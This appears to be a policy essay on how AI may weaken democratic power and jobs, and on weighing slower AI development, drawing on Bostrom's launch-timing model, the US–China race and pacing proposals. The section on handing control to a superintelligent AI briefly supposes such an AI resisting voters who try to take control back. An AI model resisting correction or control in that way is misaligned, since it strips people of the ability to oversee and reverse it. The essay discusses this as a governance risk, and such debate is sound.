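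Fear of AI may also discourage people from taking part in politics. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, used survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI replaced more jobs than it created. Those who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after accounting for political views and social background.

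A survey can't show which attitude causes the other, so Granulo and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour, and others read that it would create jobs. The first group reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI.

The experiments compare a gloomy scenario with a hopeful one, so part of the difference could come from the hopeful one raising trust. They also measure people's responses just after reading, and the effects may fade. Still, the result is a problem for campaigners, because warnings about job losses could discourage the people they want to mobilise. LMU's report on the study, *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), quotes Granulo, who suggests countering this by telling people that AI's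 future isn't fixed and that they can shape it through democratic choices.

People who fear for jobs want governments to act. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to benefit only firms and harm workers and consumers, while 33.5% thought it would complement workers' skills. The first group favoured taxing and regulating AI, as well as restricting immigration. Politicians could therefore turn anger about AI against immigrants. So far, AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why.

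To test whether voters lose power, researchers would have to compare what people want with what governments do, before and after those people lose their economic importance. Nobody can do this for AI yet, because widespread job loss has not happened.

### Do pensioners disprove the argument?

Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet they have great political influence. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. In 2010, the British government introduced the "triple lock", a policy of raising the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest.

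Pensioners are a large group that keeps its influence without working, which is strong evidence against the idea that governments look after only those who make them money. But pensioners live in a society where other people work. Most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves, so a government that cut pensions would anger them too. Workers also pay for pensions, through payroll taxes in the American system. The example of pensioners therefore can't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

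The comparison with pensioners is least reassuring for young people. Pensioners can say they earned their benefits by paying in for decades, and many own homes or shares. Someone who has never found a job has no record of contributions and usually few savings. Young people also vote less than pensioners. They could choose to vote more, but they would still have to persuade other voters to support people who had not paid in.

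A related objection is that voters could tax the new wealth. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI would run. They argue that people would keep the right to vote and could use it to stop these companies from becoming too powerful. Voters could tax the companies and share out the money, ban AI from critical sectors, or let only companies with a good record grow large. Taxing AI might also do less economic harm than taxing people, who may work less when taxes rise.

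Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would give the state more power over citizens. A government that depends on people's taxes needs their cooperation, but if people depend on government payments, the government can threaten to withhold them. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people could fall behind countries that didn't.

These replies show that redistribution carries risks, but not that it would fail. Pensioners in democracies also depend on government payments, and this tends to make them vote rather than obey. The risk would depend largely on how easily a government could withhold the money. Officials could threaten to cut off a discretionary grant, but they would find it harder to take away shares that people owned or a payment that the law guaranteed to everyone. Countries could also limit tax competition by agreeing on a minimum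 tax, though that would be difficult.

Established institutions could also protect people, as they seem to have done in Norway. Courts, parties and regular elections don't disappear when a government finds a new source of money, but they can weaken for other reasons. Drago and Laine cite Freedom House, which found that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. Governments still needed workers and taxpayers throughout those years, so that need is not enough to protect democracy.

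### Well provided for, but without a say

Even if governments shared the wealth generously, people could still lose control of their future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a "handover", in which humanity gives control of its future to a superintelligent AI it believes to be benevolent. Teslo found this vision common among people working on AI in San Francisco. People would live as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

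Unlike the intelligence curse, this requires neither poverty nor a selfish elite. One employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer a handover but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo had been in the city for only three weeks, and she acknowledges that the people building a technology don't necessarily predict its effects well. Her essay is better evidence of what some developers consider acceptable than of what will happen.

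In late November, Amodei rejected the idea of a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence.

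Supporters can reply that a wise and benevolent AI would govern better than elected politicians do. Teslo cites the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a fully trustworthy, godlike AI choose the direction for itself and humanity. But people would have to know that the AI was trustworthy before giving up control, and Teslo doubts that they could know this. In Oman, children were far more likely to survive in 2010 than in 1971, but their parents could not have voted the sultan out if he had changed his mind.

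Democracies already let unelected experts make important decisions. Central banks set interest rates, for example, but legislatures can usually change a bank's powers. If voters could take control back from an AI in the same way, giving it control would be compatible with democratic accountability. Besides the legal right to do so, voters would need enough people who understood how to run the country without the AI, and soldiers and officials who would carry out the voters' decision if the AI resisted.

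## What would going slower cost, and whom would it help?

Slower AI development would probably do little for people now looking for a first job, because the AI they compete with is already on sale. It could postpone wider job losses and give governments time to prepare. But people would wait longer for any medicines and growth that more capable AI would bring, and American companies might lose some of their lead over China. These effects depend on how long the delay lasts, and the steps Anthropic has taken so far would hold back the most capable AI by days or weeks.

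### Later medicines and growth

Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If more capable AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths. The number would be lower if clinical trials held medicine back more than a lack of discoveries does, because new drugs would have to wait for testing however fast AI found them.

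Going slower could also cost a lot in lost growth. Suppose more capable AI would raise growth from 2% to 5% a year in a $30 trillion economy. After one year the economy would be worth $31.5 trillion with the AI and $30.6 trillion without it. A one-year delay would therefore cost $900 billion in the first year, and the economy would stay about 3% smaller than it could have been. A fourteenth of that $900 billion would pay for six months of the proposed jobseeker's allowance for ten million people. So a government willing to tax the gains might help more people by allowing fast growth than by delaying it.

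Supporters of a delay answer that people will enjoy these benefits only if nothing goes badly wrong first. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses the bolder objection that society could leave most of its problems for superintelligence to solve. If the system reliably did what people wanted, it could work out how to share income or retrain workers. But its solutions would come too late for graduates who had already lost several years of training. People would also have to decide beforehand whose instructions the system should follow, which is the main question about accountability.

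### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation. Bostrom asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest lives on average. His basic model makes these assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, and the same chance of dying every year.
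- After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years.
- After a failed launch, everyone dies at once.
- Safety research reduces the risk of failure by a fixed percentage each year.

If the only choices are to launch now or never, a launch with a failure risk of x gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life. That is more than the 40 years they would have without a launch, as long as the risk is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

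If people can choose the date, each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some of them die before it happens. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the danger of failure falls. If safety research cuts that danger by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen once the danger is down to 19%. The launch should therefore wait eight months if the danger today is 20%, and about nine years if it is 50%. If the danger is 5%, the launch should happen immediately.

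The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the danger is 50% today, the best wait is 9.4 years when research cuts the danger by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years when research cuts it by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. If research cuts the danger by just 1% a year, waiting helps so little that launching at once is best.

Some of these results depend heavily on people's preferences. In the last example, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to about four years if people are moderately reluctant to gamble with their lives.

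Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then possibly pausing for months or a few years before full use, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly thinks that when people called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he thinks current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he wants to slow down now.

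### Why a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old might disagree

Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 60 more years and an 80-year-old 10. In Bostrom's model, the younger person has about a 1.7% chance of dying each year, and the older one about 10%. Suppose also that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that another year of research would reduce that risk to 18%.

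If the launch happens today, the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old each have an 80% chance of surviving it. If it happens in a year, the 20-year-old's chance of living until then and surviving the launch is 98.3% × 82%, or 80.6%, so waiting helps slightly. The 80-year-old's chance is 90% × 82%, or 74%, so waiting hurts.

The table applies Bostrom's formula to both of them and to his average person, with research cutting the risk by 10% a year.

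| Risk if launched today | Best wait for the 20-year-old | Best wait for the average person | Best wait for the 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 4 years | 8 months | None |
| 50% | 13 years | 9 years | 4 months |
| 80% | 17 years | 14 years | 5 years |

The 20-year-old should wait until the risk falls to 13%, while the 80-year-old should accept 48%. The real difference is probably larger, because a person's risk of dying isn't the same every year. Bostrom puts it at 0.05 to 0.08% a year for healthy people in their early twenties, far below the 1.7% in this example. A 20-year-old could therefore wait much longer than four years with very little risk of dying in the meantime.

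Many people also care about their relatives. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want superintelligence sooner for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

The calculation covers only survival. Young people also have more future wages to lose, which gives them another reason to prefer a slower pace.

### Criticisms of the model

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. People of any age can therefore disagree about speed because they estimate the danger differently.

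Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes them for later work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that its stance is the correct one.

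The results also depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average person's life, the best wait at a 20% risk would rise from eight months to almost 11 years under the same formula. Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting safer. Bostrom writes that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years might make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

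Bostrom argues that poor people should prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain, but this is true only if the gains reach them. If superintelligence greatly improved medicine but left people without wages, savings or political influence, many of them might have little access to treatment.

Bostrom himself writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

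### Would China take the lead?

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An American lead of 6 to 12 months at most would seem to leave room for only a short delay.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that computing power matters more than how many months the United States is ahead of China. The United States has about nine times as much computing power. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

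Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If American companies could use only 15% of theirs to develop new capabilities, that would still be 1.35 units, more than China's entire supply. But five equal companies working separately would have only 0.27 units each, and China might pool its computing power in one project. Parrack discusses this objection and the possibilities that export controls fail or that the United States loses its lead by accident.

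Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. They could still catch up, but they would need to do more of the work themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less confident, because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to reach an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Rivalry with China is therefore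 a weak objection to a delay of a few months, but a strong one to a pause of many years by the United States alone.

### New models and existing ones

A ban on new frontier models would leave existing ones in use, so employers could go on giving beginners' tasks to AI for years. Young Americans have lost ground in jobs exposed to AI while employers used models that were already available, and most firms have hardly begun to reorganise around those models.

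Some limits on AI development could even speed up the replacement of entry-level workers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift computing power away from research on new capabilities. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for such research from 64% to 19% and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. That would give it 2.7 times as much computing power for running existing models, which would probably make them cheaper and so more tempting as replacements for entry-level workers.

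A long pause might still help some entry-level workers if firms have stopped hiring because they expect much better models soon, but there is little evidence that firms do this.

The people most likely to benefit from going slower are those whose work AI cannot yet do reliably, including many experienced workers. To protect current jobseekers more directly, governments would have to slow the use of AI, for example with the temporary tax on automation that Lehr and Restrepo modelled.

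### How much time would the proposals buy?

Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's modelling of AI progress. *ai futures timelines and takeoff model dec 2025 update* (2025) describes an early version of the project's current model. That version predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence, and accounts for AI speeding up research on later AI.

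This estimate is for a six-week delay to pretraining while other research continues. Anthropic can use the time to find better methods, so its next model may make up most of the lost ground. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down further.

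A waiting period would have more effect, because it would apply to one model after another. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The first three rows below give Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

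| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

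The last row is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

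All these estimates come from one group's methods, and that group expects AI to speed up its own development greatly. If AI progress depends more on long training runs than the group believes, delaying those runs would gain more time than estimated. Even so, few of these delays would give institutions the time they need. An extra five months would hardly help a university redesign its degrees. Congress might be able to pass a law on unemployment benefits in a year, but only if it used the time.

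### Comparing the alternatives

Governments could combine the measures below, since each leaves at least one of the three harms largely untouched.

| Measure | Beginners' losses now | General job loss later | Lack of public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| International limit | Little effect | Could postpone it for years | Gives governments more power over companies |
| Speed limits on AI improving itself | Little effect, or worse if existing AI gets cheaper | Could postpone it by weeks to about a year | Helps if the law sets them and outsiders check them |
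| Subsidised first jobs | Helps directly | Helps only while people's work is still useful | No effect |
| Income support | Replaces some pay, but not training | Replaces some pay | No effect, or more dependence on the state |
| Shared ownership of capital | Little effect at first | Could provide a growing income | Helps if citizens control the shares |

**An international limit** would provide the most time. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. Ten years would be long enough to train new teachers and send several classes of students through redesigned courses.

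But an agreement between governments would not necessarily give citizens control. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders, and negotiators often work in secret. The campaign group PauseAI therefore wants strong democratic control over powerful AI even if it is safe. Bostrom warns that countries could cheat, that enforcement could become oppressive, or that a temporary limit could become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended.

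Speed limits can cap the computing power used for research or delay companies' use of new models in research. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay works better over the long term. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht likes the idea of matching speed to what institutions can handle, but complains that nobody has agreed on what this means in practice.

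**Subsidised first jobs** address the training problem most directly. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $60,000 a year but produces only $45,000 of useful work because AI now does the simple tasks. A $15,000 subsidy would cover the difference. Paying it for 275,000 beginners, a tenth of those who left high school for work or finished a degree in 2024, would cost about $4.1 billion a year. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the trainees anyway. The subsidy would also have to rise if AI made beginners' work less valuable.

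Income support can reach people more quickly, though it doesn't train them. It could help with general job loss if governments could raise the money.

**Shared ownership** would give everyone some of the income from AI. If a public fund held $10 trillion in shares and paid out 3% a year, each of about 270 million American adults would receive roughly $1,100 a year. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would take a fund of about $180 trillion. A fund could grow that large only if AI made the economy much richer. A delay would postpone that growth, and so would also postpone the point at which shared ownership could replace most people's wages.
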